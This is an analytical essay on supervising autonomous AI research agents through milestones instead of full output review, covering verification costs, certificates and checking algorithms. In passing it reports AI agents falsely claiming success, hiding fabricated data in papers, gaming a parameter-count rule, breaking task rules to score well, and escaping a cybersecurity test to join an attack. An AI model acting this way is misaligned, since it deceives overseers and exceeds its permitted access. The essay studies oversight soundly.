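# Does confirming a research milestone require reviewing the research?

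## Steering automated research by milestones

AI research agents are programs, built on large language models, that do research with little supervision. The model receives a goal and some tools, such as a search engine, a code editor and a machine to run experiments on. It then works in a loop, taking an action and using the result to pick the next one, sometimes for days. The traditional way to supervise this work is output review, in which a competent reader checks the individual products of the research, such as code, data, arguments and papers, for mistakes. Milestone steering is a proposal for supervising research that arrives faster than anyone can read it. People set goals, confirm whether the research reached them and choose the next goals accordingly, without reviewing everything the agents produced on the way.

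The proposal only helps if confirming a goal takes much less reading than reviewing the research. That is open to dispute, since someone has to examine some evidence before declaring that the goal has been met.

### What agents deliver, and how much of it people read

Like a research group, an agent usually produces a paper backed by code, logs of experimental runs, data and sometimes formal proofs. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that starts from a machine-learning problem for which there is already a good published method. The system lists that method's weaknesses, generates ideas for a better one, and tests them on a small part of the benchmark and then on all of it. It removes components one at a time to see which ones help, and writes the paper. A simulated reviewer criticises the draft, and the system runs further experiments in response.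 From 107 problems it produced 86 papers, each with its codebase. On the problems where the team measured cost, a paper took about two and a half days and $3,765 on average. Two AI reviewers rated all 86 papers, and nine human reviewers read 33 of them.

Reading the papers alone would not have been enough, either. When the team switched off the agents that repair mismatches, 11 of 50 papers described a different method from the one in the code, and one codebase got its score by breaking its task's rules.

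Other systems work faster. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) started on 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in a little over 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) uses the first 103 to test a visual tool that helps experts choose which papers deserve their attention. Experts have to be selective because most of the papers seem to be weak. *FARS* (2026), the paper on the system, reports that an automated reviewer placed three of 165 papers (1.8%) above its acceptance threshold.

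A small team can do all of this. Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, gave ordinary coding agents a statement of scope, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). They paid $800 a month in subscriptions, and within a few weeks they had material for 45 papers and 8 programmes of laboratory experiments, 1,699 pages in all. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two could read in a week. The researchers estimated that a full review would take about 160 working days, at three days for each of the 53 items, and they think three days is probably too short. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but much of the corpus was still unread when they published.

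*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), estimates that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything behind OpenAI's recent result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Reviewers can instead read the 166-page report on the proof, though even that was still under independent review when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September.

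Pistillo and colleagues also estimate that staff at frontier AI companies review less than 0.01% of what agents do internally. This figure mostly concerns monitoring for harmful behaviour. At Anthropic, for instance, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. How much agent research people check for correctness is a separate question, with little public data. The pressure on reviewers is growing as agents do more work for each human workday. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* gives a ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday in the company's research organisation in mid-August 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues put it at 5.7 by November.

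### One programme under both kinds of supervision

Suppose three hydrologists use agents to develop a better seven-day flood forecast for a river basin. In a month, the agents write 60 reports, each with its code and runs.

Under output review, the hydrologists read all 60 reports. At three working days each, this takes 180 working days, or about three months for the three of them, compared with one month of work by the agents. In return, they see how the work was done. For example, one of them might notice in the fourth report that a data-cleaning script deletes days with implausibly high water, including the days of real floods. She can then order a correction before most of the later work builds on the mistake.

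Under milestone steering, the hydrologists first set a milestone, a stated result that the programme is meant to reach and that people use to direct it. Theirs is a forecast whose error is at least 20% below that of the current one. They also set an acceptance criterion, the condition that must hold before the milestone counts as met. Here, the forecast must achieve the 20% reduction on records from forty river gauges, which the hydrologists keep on a computer the agents cannot reach. At the end of the month, one hydrologist spends an afternoon running the final model on those records and comparing its error with the current forecast's. If the new forecast falls short, she can point the agents to other data or end the programme; if it succeeds, she sets the next goal. She can redirect the work only once a month, whereas someone reading the reports could do so after each one.

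She can safely leave most of the 60 reports unopened. A report on an abandoned idea may be full of mistakes without affecting the milestone. But if the final model also applies the cleaning script to the forty gauges, the script removes the flood days from the test, the error drops, and she records a success that never happened. That makes the script a load-bearing output, meaning that if it fails, the research has missed its milestone. She can't detect the script's failure from her two numbers, so the objection that confirming a milestone requires reviewing the work has force here.

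Something similar happened at Purdue. Agents there built software that produces lower bounds for optimisation problems, each with a certificate, which is a file of evidence that a separate checking program can verify. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, 188 of the old bounds passed, and a fresh run certified 203. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the audit showed some of the justifications to be invalid but did not show any of the bounds to be false. Still, anyone who had set "250 certified bounds" as a milestone would have marked it as met after the first report. The output that mattered was the checking program, a small item among hundreds of pages.

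### What a person needs to know in order to correct the course

Some of this division of labour already exists. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The amount of work they oversee is growing. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, experiments per researcher at the company reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

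People correct automated research through decisions of this kind, and each decision depends on what they believe the research has achieved. If a team wrongly believes that its agents have fixed a dangerous behaviour in a model, it still has full authority to stop but sees no reason to. The reverse mistake usually does less harm, but a team that cannot recognise success will abandon good lines of work or repeat them.

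An agent's claim to have reached a milestone is poor evidence that it has. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on one author's experience, describes systems that oversell their work, stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on the large or difficult tasks that people set milestones for. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites an OpenAI test with impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models may do better, but a person who cannot check their work has no way to know whether they do.

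Requiring a human signature on everything doesn't help much either. Pistillo and colleagues argue that reviewers faced with too much output either approve it without real scrutiny or hand the checking to more agents. An outsider can't tell from a signature whether the signer reviewed the work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sketches a looser arrangement, in which the research continues while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they spot a problem. The agents then don't have to wait, but people still have to be able to spot the problem.

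### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How hard that is depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. In the flood programme, comparing two error figures is a crisp task, while judging whether the new forecast is good enough to base evacuations on is a fuzzy one.

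Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, although few could write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically wrong. They count steering a body of research among these tasks, because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. So people who steer by milestones still have a difficult judgement to make, even when every milestone is crisp.

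Carlsmith divides research more finely, by the question an evaluator has to answer. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, the evaluator asks whether a metric improved. In normal science, the evaluator asks whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is right. He expects evaluation to be hardest in conceptual research, such as philosophy, where there are no experiments or formal methods to use and people can only think about the problem. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) draws a related conclusion from practice, that researchers gain most from agents when they can specify the expected behaviour in advance and test it automatically.

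The border is less clear than the definitions suggest. Bowkis and colleagues observe that in automated red teaming, where agents probe a model for bad behaviour, somebody has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the situations that might provoke them and interpret the transcripts. A count of zero depends on all of those choices, even though the task looks crisp because the agents either find bad behaviour or they don't.

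### What checks agent research at present

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, searched the literature up to June 2026 for systems of this kind and asked what an outside reviewer could inspect. They covered mainly research on AI itself, where code and runs are open to inspection in principle. The usual checks differ a good deal from one stage of research to the next:

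| Stage | Usual check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and hypotheses | A novelty rating by a language model or a small panel | Whether the idea is new and would survive a test |
| Literature and writing | Whether the citations support the text | Feasible in principle, still unreliable in practice |
| Coding and execution | Working code, or a score on data kept aside for the test | Weak baselines; results picked from many attempts |
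| Review and repeated cycles | A model's verdict on another model's work, or an internal metric | Whether the verdict or metric tracks the truth |

The mechanical checks are mostly in the middle of the research process, where the programs run. At the start, when someone decides what is worth studying, and at the end, when someone decides whether a result is real, the evidence is mostly opinion, often a model's. The novelty ratings look especially weak. The survey cites an experiment by Si and colleagues (2025), who carried out ideas from both language models and people and found that ideas rated highly novel as proposals did not hold up once tried.

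The developers' disclosures follow a similar pattern. They published code for 20 of the 24 systems that can run, but they published the random seeds or execution traces a reviewer would need to reproduce a run for only 9, and reported a method of checking novelty for only 9. They disclosed how they selected the result they present for 16 systems. For the other 8, a reader cannot know how many failures preceded the success. The figures for code are more reliable than those for novelty. When a second annotator relabelled ten of the systems from abstracts alone, the two annotators agreed 90% of the time on released material, but 60% of the time on novelty checks and on selection. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the published code still runs.

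Nine of the systems feed their results back into the next round of research. In seven, the feedback is internal, such as a benchmark score or an automated review. For an eighth, the published material does not show the feedback its developers claim. Only the ninth, CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates agents built on language models, uses a physical measurement to choose each new experiment. Ding and colleagues leave ChatBattery out of the nine because its laboratory synthesis tests only the final candidate and does not guide the steps before it. Testing only the final candidate is a shortcoming for their purpose, but it may be enough for someone steering by milestones, if the candidate is what they asked for and the laboratory test measures the property they care about.

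## The objection that confirming a milestone means reviewing the work

The hydrologist who runs the new forecast on forty gauges saves herself months of reading, but one faulty cleaning script can make her result worthless. A critic can turn this into a general argument that the saving isn't real:

1. To steer by milestones, people need to know whether the research has reached each one.
2. The agents' own report does not settle that.
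3. To settle it, people have to evaluate the results that the milestone rests on.
4. Evaluating those results is output review.
5. So milestone steering saves no review.

Each of the four premises is true for only some research. Even when all four are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a milestone may depend on only a small part of what the agents produced.

### Testing the premises

People need to know whether the research has reached a milestone when they are about to rely on it. If the hydrologists plan to replace the current forecast with the new one, an unnoticed failure means worse flood warnings. They can take the agents' word for it when they are only choosing which of two ideas the agents should try tomorrow, because a wrong guess wastes only a day of machine time. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) make the same distinction in *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on research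 with AI. They argue that verification debt, the checking people still have to do on a result, builds up only once somebody uses the unchecked result in a later claim or decision, so a speculative idea can stay unchecked as long as everyone treats it as speculative. They would concentrate the checking at "decision gates", where people examine whatever the next step depends on and an accountable person openly accepts any remaining risk.

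There is good evidence that an agent's report can hide a failure. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave an artificial classification task to two open-source research systems. Both systems sometimes invented their own datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. The team then built an automated auditor to detect methodological flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished papers, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Both research systems are old by now, but the comparison still shows how little a paper may reveal about the work behind it.

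An admission of failure is easier to believe than a claim of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave agents six days to answer them. During the work, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both of the agents' papers. Anyone whose milestone was a publishable paper could have learned from the agents' records that the agents had missed it. Such records could mislead if an agent deliberately held back good research, a possibility that Carlsmith takes seriously.

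The same study gives an example of a milestone that people can judge only by looking at the underlying results. It faulted the agents for choosing data and experiments without good reasons and for drawing conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Nobody could have found these faults without looking at the data and experiments. By contrast, if the flood forecast performs well on forty gauges that the agents never saw, and the test itself is sound, it doesn't matter whether the ideas that led to it were good.

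People can also judge a result by what they know about the system that produced it, which is called process-focused evaluation. In Carlsmith's example, someone who can't follow string theory may still trust a textbook on it because of the professors' reputation and peer review. He points out that ordinary reading relies on such knowledge too. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent one so consistent. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that the programmer is trying to hide, so she can rely on it only if she has grounds to think that he isn't hiding any. This both weakens and supports the objection, because people have an alternative to reading the results, but with AI agents they have less of the background knowledge that makes reading reliable.

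Finally, evaluating results sometimes requires a reader. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts on the exact question of each paper, and days of their time, so they could study only two papers. But a program can rerun a computation and compare the answers without anyone reading the code. Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish such mechanical checks from judgement by agents and judgement by people, and in their runs they could not finish the judgement by people.

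### Cost and the endless chain

The objection is that confirming a milestone takes about as much skilled human time as reviewing the work. People who raise it often have a second objection in mind, that the checking would never end, because each check is itself work that may contain mistakes and so needs its own check.

A check can have one of these problems without the other. The program that checked the Purdue agents' certificates took almost no human time, but until agents audited it, it accepted steps it should have rejected, and one can ask whether the audit needs checking too. Grading the two machine-learning papers took a lot of human time, but few people would ask for a second panel to check the first.

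Even an endless chain of checks can take little time in total. If the first check takes five hours and each later check takes a tenth as long as the one before, the total stays below 5.6 hours however many checks follow. So showing that checks are quick does not show where to stop checking. Research by people also needs an agreed stopping point, but agreeing on one does not make the checks any quicker.

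### What confirmation costs

Suppose agents produce N outputs and each takes r hours to review, so reviewing all of them takes N × r hours. Let k be the number of outputs that a milestone depends on, and let c be the hours of skilled human time needed to establish that the research met the acceptance criterion. If the objection is right, c is at least k × r.

A programme might have 1,000 outputs that take two hours each to review. It might also have four milestones, each resting on 60 outputs that the others don't use.

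| What people do | Hours | Share of full review |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 outputs | 2,000 | 100% |
| Read only the 240 load-bearing outputs | 480 | 24% |
| Run one five-hour check for each milestone | 20 | 1% |

In the middle row, people confirm every milestone by reading everything it rests on, as the objection requires. They still save 1,520 hours, because they skip the 760 outputs that no milestone rests on. Many of these outputs will come from abandoned lines of work, which nobody needs to read unless the agents later used something from them. In the last row, people save another 460 hours, but this depends on having a check that takes much less time than reading, and many results have no such check.

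When research involves a lot of searching, someone confirming the result can skip much of that work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model started with more than 600 ideas and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, and mathematicians then read and condensed the argument. Checking whether the proof is valid doesn't require refuting the discarded ideas.

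The comparison also favors full review by assuming that a team has 2,000 hours, which few do. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that if researchers write ten times as many journal manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, each manuscript gets about a tenth of the attention. A team with 480 hours could spend the full two hours on each of the 240 load-bearing outputs, or 29 minutes on each of the 1,000 outputs. If a proper review takes two hours, the second option would leave every output without one.

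How a team chooses what to read also matters. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents an economic model of a journal whose editor cannot see a submission's quality and must judge it partly by its scope, or roughly how ambitious it is. As AI makes ambitious work easier to produce, weaker researchers can better imitate stronger ones, and reviewers spend more of their time on weaker papers. Beyond a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This would not happen if the editor could see quality directly. The result is theoretical and concerns journals, but it suggests an advantage of milestones. A team that knows what a milestone depends on can use that to choose what to read instead of guessing from appearances.

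Finding out what a milestone depends on takes time too. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that research teams keep a map linking each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests, with a record of who has checked what. Agents could draft the map, but experts would have to confirm it. If confirming it took three minutes per output, it would add 50 hours to the 480 hours of review. The outputs the milestone depends on may also be harder to review than the rest, since broader work generally takes longer to verify. At six hours each, they would take 1,440 hours, and full review would take 2,960. Skipping the other 760 outputs would still save 1,520 hours, but that would be about half of the total instead of three-quarters.

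The saving in reading time disappears when a milestone depends on nearly every output. If each of the four milestones depended on 250 separate outputs, confirming them by reading would take the full 2,000 hours. This is likely in software where every module runs in the finished product, or in a long proof that uses every lemma. It also happens when the milestone is a negative result. Suppose the hydrologists ask whether any method of a certain type can beat the current forecast, and the agents report that none can. The failed attempts are then the evidence, and a badly run attempt could hide a method that works. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made this kind of mistake. They rejected hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated themselves, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

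Sometimes people need to know only how many attempts there were. Luo and colleagues found that both of their systems chose which experiments to report partly by how well the experiments scored on the test data. With enough attempts, one will score well by luck. To allow for this, a person needs a complete list of the attempts but doesn't have to review each one.

The objection is strongest when output grows. Suppose the agents produce 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000. If the number of outputs the milestone depends on also grows tenfold, reading them takes 4,800 hours instead of 480. That is still 24% of full review, but the team is no larger. Skipping abandoned work cuts the reading by a constant factor, so reading time still grows with output. The team can keep up only if the check takes roughly the same time however much work the milestone depends on.

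There is little direct evidence on how much of the saving remains in practice. Both Achim and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey in which 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output, while a small majority spend a quarter or less. This is only weak evidence against the claim that checking uses up the whole saving, because scientists for whom it did would probably not report saving time at all.

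### What else people learn from reading the work

The calculations so far cover only the use of review to confirm results. People who read research as it appears also get other things from it, and a team that stops reading has to get them some other way or do without.

Reading the work can give an early warning, as it does for the hydrologist who spots the cleaning script in the fourth report. It also helps people understand the work so they can decide what to do next. A person who knew only that the two machine-learning papers had failed would not know what to change. By reading the papers and logs, Kirgis and colleagues learned that the agents had responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments, and had finished after spending less than half of their $3,000 model budget. Someone could use these findings to give better instructions.

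Gusev and Bernal Neira make a broader case for understanding. Models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes, so an error in a few popular models could spread through a whole literature, and only people who understand the field independently would be likely to notice. A field that stops training such people can't quickly replace them. Gusev and Bernal Neira want enough people who understand the field deeply enough to audit samples and judge where the work should go, which is much less than having someone review all the output.

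Readers may also notice side effects that no milestone covers. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount how OpenAI agents got out of an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Someone who looked only at the test scores, or only at finished papers and code, could have missed this, because the evidence for what agents did on the way is mostly in their logs.

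A correct result can still be harmful. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a drug-discovery model that, once redirected to look for toxic molecules, generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known nerve agents. Checking that each molecule was as toxic as predicted would not have raised the question of whether anyone should produce such a list. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest asking this question separately, because a reviewer asked about correctness, novelty and usefulness may never consider it.

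### When an error surfaces late

Under milestone steering, people may learn of a mistake only when a milestone check fails, and the failure often doesn't show what the mistake is. In the worst case, they have to read all 60 outputs under the milestone, which takes 120 hours, then fix the mistake and repeat the five-hour check.

If one of the four checks fails, the total rises from 20 hours to 145. If all four fail once, it rises to 520, which is slightly more than the 480 hours it would take to read the load-bearing outputs from the start, but about a quarter of the time a full review would take. Assuming the repairs work, checking first takes less time than reading those outputs from the start unless more than nine in ten checks fail.

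The agents also have to redo work. This may not cost much money, but the calendar time can matter more. If a month's work rests on a bad script, the hydrologists may lose the month.

Many software engineers believe that mistakes become much more expensive to fix the longer they go unnoticed. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced most citations for this belief to a few old sources, above all a 1981 book by Barry Boehm. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM had reported that some late fixes cost more than a hundred times as much as early ones, but the data behind those figures were not available. The team also examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed for late fixes.

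All 171 projects used the same development method, from the employer of two of the researchers, so other projects may differ. Research may differ too, because a false finding can change which questions people ask next. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that each step built on an unchecked result makes an error more serious and harder to trace. They expect this to be manageable when claims form a single chain, and harder when many claims depend on one another. They offer no measurements, but their account is compatible with the software data, since the effort a late fix takes would depend on how much other work relied on the mistake.

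One way to limit the damage is to check more often. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies a similar problem in long computations, where an error can corrupt the data without stopping the program. The computer saves its state at intervals so it can return to a good copy. Frequent saving takes time, but if the saves are far apart, each error destroys more work. The best interval is about √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between errors.

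This formula assumes that an error destroys, on average, half an interval of work. If people can find errors only by running a check, they may have to redo everything since the last one, and the same reasoning gives a best interval of √(Vμ), where V is the time the check takes. Suppose the flood programme suffers a serious error about once every 50 working days, and the agents wait half a day for each check. The best interval is then √(0.5 × 50), or five working days, and checking and redoing work would take up about 20% of the time. Monthly checks would raise that to over 40%, nearly all of it spent redoing work, and daily checks to about half, nearly all of it spent checking. In practice an error rarely spoils everything since the last check, so the best interval is probably somewhat longer than a week.

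More frequent milestones are practical if each can be checked quickly. Twenty checks of five hours each take 100 hours, or 5% of the time needed for a full review. But if people have to confirm milestones by reading the work, the extra ones may take more time than they seem to. A weekly milestone can rest on work that the agents would have dropped by the end of the month, so somebody has to read outputs they could otherwise have skipped. With enough intermediate milestones, people end up reading nearly everything.

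All of these calculations assume that a check eventually catches the error, but a quick check may pass a milestone that the research has not reached. Reading the 60 outputs takes 115 hours more than running the five-hour check, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough of these false passes. If a false pass takes 1,000 hours of skilled work to put right, reading has to lower its probability by more than 11.5 percentage points. A reduction of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough if a false pass does harm equivalent to losing 100,000 hours.

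Reading may reduce the risk less than people expect. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

The harm from a false pass depends on how people use the result. Carlsmith observes that when bad work misleads researchers trying to make AI more capable, usually a training run fails and they can try again. If the bad work is part of the argument that a powerful system is safe to use, they may not get a second attempt. In that case, a small gain in accuracy can justify reading every output the argument relies on, though confirming the milestone is still no reason to read the abandoned ones.

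## What makes a result cheap to check

If verifying a solution were always easier than producing one, as many people in computer science and AI safety believe, it would be easy to find checks that take about the same time however much work went into a milestone. Leike builds on this principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding the bugs in a large code base, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

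### Is checking easier than producing?

The belief draws on a class of problems that computer scientists call NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly, meaning the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an everyday example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Most computer scientists think NP includes problems that no program can solve quickly, though nobody has proved it.

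John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people have concluded too much from this. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the lesson is only that verification is easier than generation where verification is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

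One reply is that the example leaves out the evidence. Whoever writes the program should also have to prove that it halts, and the checker can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Another commenter compares the task to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile only a millionth of an inch over six inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

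Wentworth answered that sending work back doesn't help against an adversary, who looks for work that seems clearly fine but isn't. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. His critic agreed that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, but argued that people can easily confirm a security hole once somebody has pointed it out. A third participant objected that fixing one flaw after another never establishes that none are left. Much of the disagreement arises because a report of a flaw comes with its own evidence, as in Leike's example, while a claim that there are no flaws usually doesn't.

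Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies the argument to household goods. He rejects the view, which he attributes to fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that verifying solutions is generally easy. He expects that close research into almost anything in his house would turn up faults he would have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. In the comments, he says he couldn't verify which refrigerator is best for him because he can't state his long-term values precisely enough. Outsourced code raises a similar problem. Tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but he thinks writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code.

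Commenters disputed that Christiano holds this view. One of them said the post runs together two separate claims, since it may be hard to tell whether a refrigerator has hidden faults and still be much easier than building a better one from scratch. Wentworth replied that the properties people can easily check seldom include everything they care about. For example, a desk and chair may seem fine at first but give their owner a sore neck much later. Another commenter observed that the refrigerator buyer's problem is the lack of a criterion, not computation. If he could write a formula that scored refrigerators, a program could score every model on the market and pick the best.

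### Checking compared with reviewing

The whole exchange compares checking results with producing them, but in milestone steering the agents produce the results. People therefore have to choose between checking the milestone and reviewing the outputs it rests on.

Verifying a result can be faster than generating it but no faster than reviewing the research, or the reverse. Suppose agents spend 10,000 hours finding an argument, and an expert can confirm it only by reading the 60 outputs it rests on, which takes 120 hours. Verification is more than 80 times faster than generation, but the objection still holds because the expert has to review all the work the argument depends on. Now suppose many agents working in parallel produce 60 outputs in one hour, and a five-hour test confirms the result. Verification takes five times as long as generation, but it saves 115 hours compared with reading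 the outputs.

It also matters whether a check takes a person's time or a computer's. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that one person built and applied to fourteen problems in October 2026, for about $180 in model use. One of its searches took 42 minutes and $0.60 to find a quantum state showing that a noisy channel can carry quantum information at a slightly higher noise level than anyone had certified. The certificate needed about 45 minutes of processor time for each of its endpoints. The check therefore took at least as long as the search, but it took hardly any skilled human time. Ganesan didn't have to write the certifying program, because the holders of the previous record had published theirs.

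### How certificates work

That program worked from a certificate, so it could confirm the result without retracing how the agents had found it. The simplest example is a factorisation. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone who receives 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer, however they were found. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the same example with two 1,000-digit primes, which can be checked in a split second but are practically impossible to find from their product. The security of the internet depends on this gap.

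The same claim can be very hard to check without the certificate. A commenter on the halting example notes that anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Someone given only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but someone also given the primes can just multiply them and quickly test that each is prime.

Some results need no extra evidence if the checker makes use of chance. Suppose agents multiply two matrices A and B, each a grid of numbers with n rows and n columns, and deliver the product C. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper test in 1977:

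1. Draw a random vector r, a list of n entries that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two answers. If they differ, C is wrong.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3n². A correct C always passes, and a wrong C passes a round with probability at most one half. To see why, suppose an entry in column j of C is off by d. Changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 then changes the gap between the two answers in that row by d, whatever the other entries of r are, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values.

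For instance, suppose the true product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), but the agents deliver (6, 5) and (8, 7). Multiplying either matrix by the vector (1, 1) adds up each row and gives 11 and 15, so the mistake goes undetected. Multiplying by (1, 0) reveals it by picking out the first column, which is 5 and 7 in the true product but 6 and 8 in the agents' version.

Each repetition of the test with a fresh vector halves the risk, so a wrong matrix passes t rounds with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for recomputing the product, and a wrong matrix has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Faster ways of multiplying matrices narrow the gap, but no known method needs only about n² steps.

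Programmers can also write certifying algorithms, which return a certificate with each answer. For example, given 252 and 198, a certifying algorithm for the greatest common divisor returns 18 together with the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. A checking program confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 18, so no larger common divisor exists. If a bug in the algorithm produces a wrong answer, the checker catches it unless the checker has a bug that hides the error. This is unlikely when the two bugs are independent, but an agent that writes both programs could make the same mistake twice.

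In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to computer security. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, an operating system publishes a safety policy. The policy might forbid a program that filters network traffic from touching memory outside its own area. Whoever supplies a filter attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the system checks the proof before running the filter. If someone tampers with the filter or the proof, either the check fails or the filter still obeys the policy. The system's designers write the policy once and can apply it to every filter. But the proof covers only what the policy mentions, so a filter that obeys the memory rule but discards the wrong traffic would pass.

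### Conditions for a cheap check

These examples suggest what a team needs in order to confirm a milestone without reading the work:

1. The team fixes the criterion before the work starts.
2. The result arrives with the evidence needed to check it.
3. The check gives the same answer however the agents found the result.
4. The team knows a limit on how often the check passes a wrong result.
5. The criterion says what the team meant.

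If people choose the criterion after seeing the results, they can pick one that the results happen to meet. To judge how impressive that is, they would have to read some of the research to learn what else the agents tried. Any random choices in the check, however, should be made after the agents submit their results. Agents that knew the random vectors in Freivalds' algorithm in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes every round.

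The flood forecast fails the third condition if the model supplies the script that cleans the records from the forty gauges, because the script then becomes part of the check and somebody has to read it. The hydrologist could avoid this by preparing the records herself and accepting only the model's forecasts.

Even a checker with a small error rate may pass wrong answers when agents can try many times. If they submit 10,000 wrong matrices and the checker runs five rounds on each, more than 300 could pass. With twenty rounds, the chance that even one passes is about 1%. Ordinary software tests rarely have a known limit on their error rate, because a wrong program may fail on very few inputs. Ganesan's agents found an extreme case with sorting networks, which sort a list by comparing pairs of positions in a fixed sequence. The best published network for 31 inputs uses 180 comparisons. The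 agents built one with 179 that failed on only one of the roughly 2.1 billion possible lists of zeros and ones. Testing a million random lists would have missed the failure 99.95% of the time. Ganesan's system used a program that tests all 2.1 billion in about 15 seconds. Testing all of them is enough because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list.

Even a check that meets all the other conditions can test the wrong thing. A team therefore also needs a specification check, which establishes that the criterion tested matches what the people who set the milestone meant. One of Ganesan's tasks asked for the smallest transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that can add two ten-digit numbers. The agents found one with five parameters. In the next session, they took two and a half minutes to reduce the count to one by rewriting the other four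 as constants in the program, which the rule didn't count as parameters. The network still added correctly, but it was no smaller in the sense Ganesan intended. Wentworth's refrigerator is a harder case, because the buyer can't say what he means even after seeing the result.

Wei gives a similar list of what makes a task easy to verify, but his purpose is training AI systems on such tasks. He wants agreed answers, fast checks that can run in large numbers, little noise and a score that ranks solutions. A milestone doesn't need a ranking, since the research either reached it or didn't. Wei also argues that people can optimise virtually anything they can measure. If he is right, agents will become very good at meeting whatever criterion a team writes down, even if it doesn't match what the team meant.

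### Claims that something exists, and claims that nothing does

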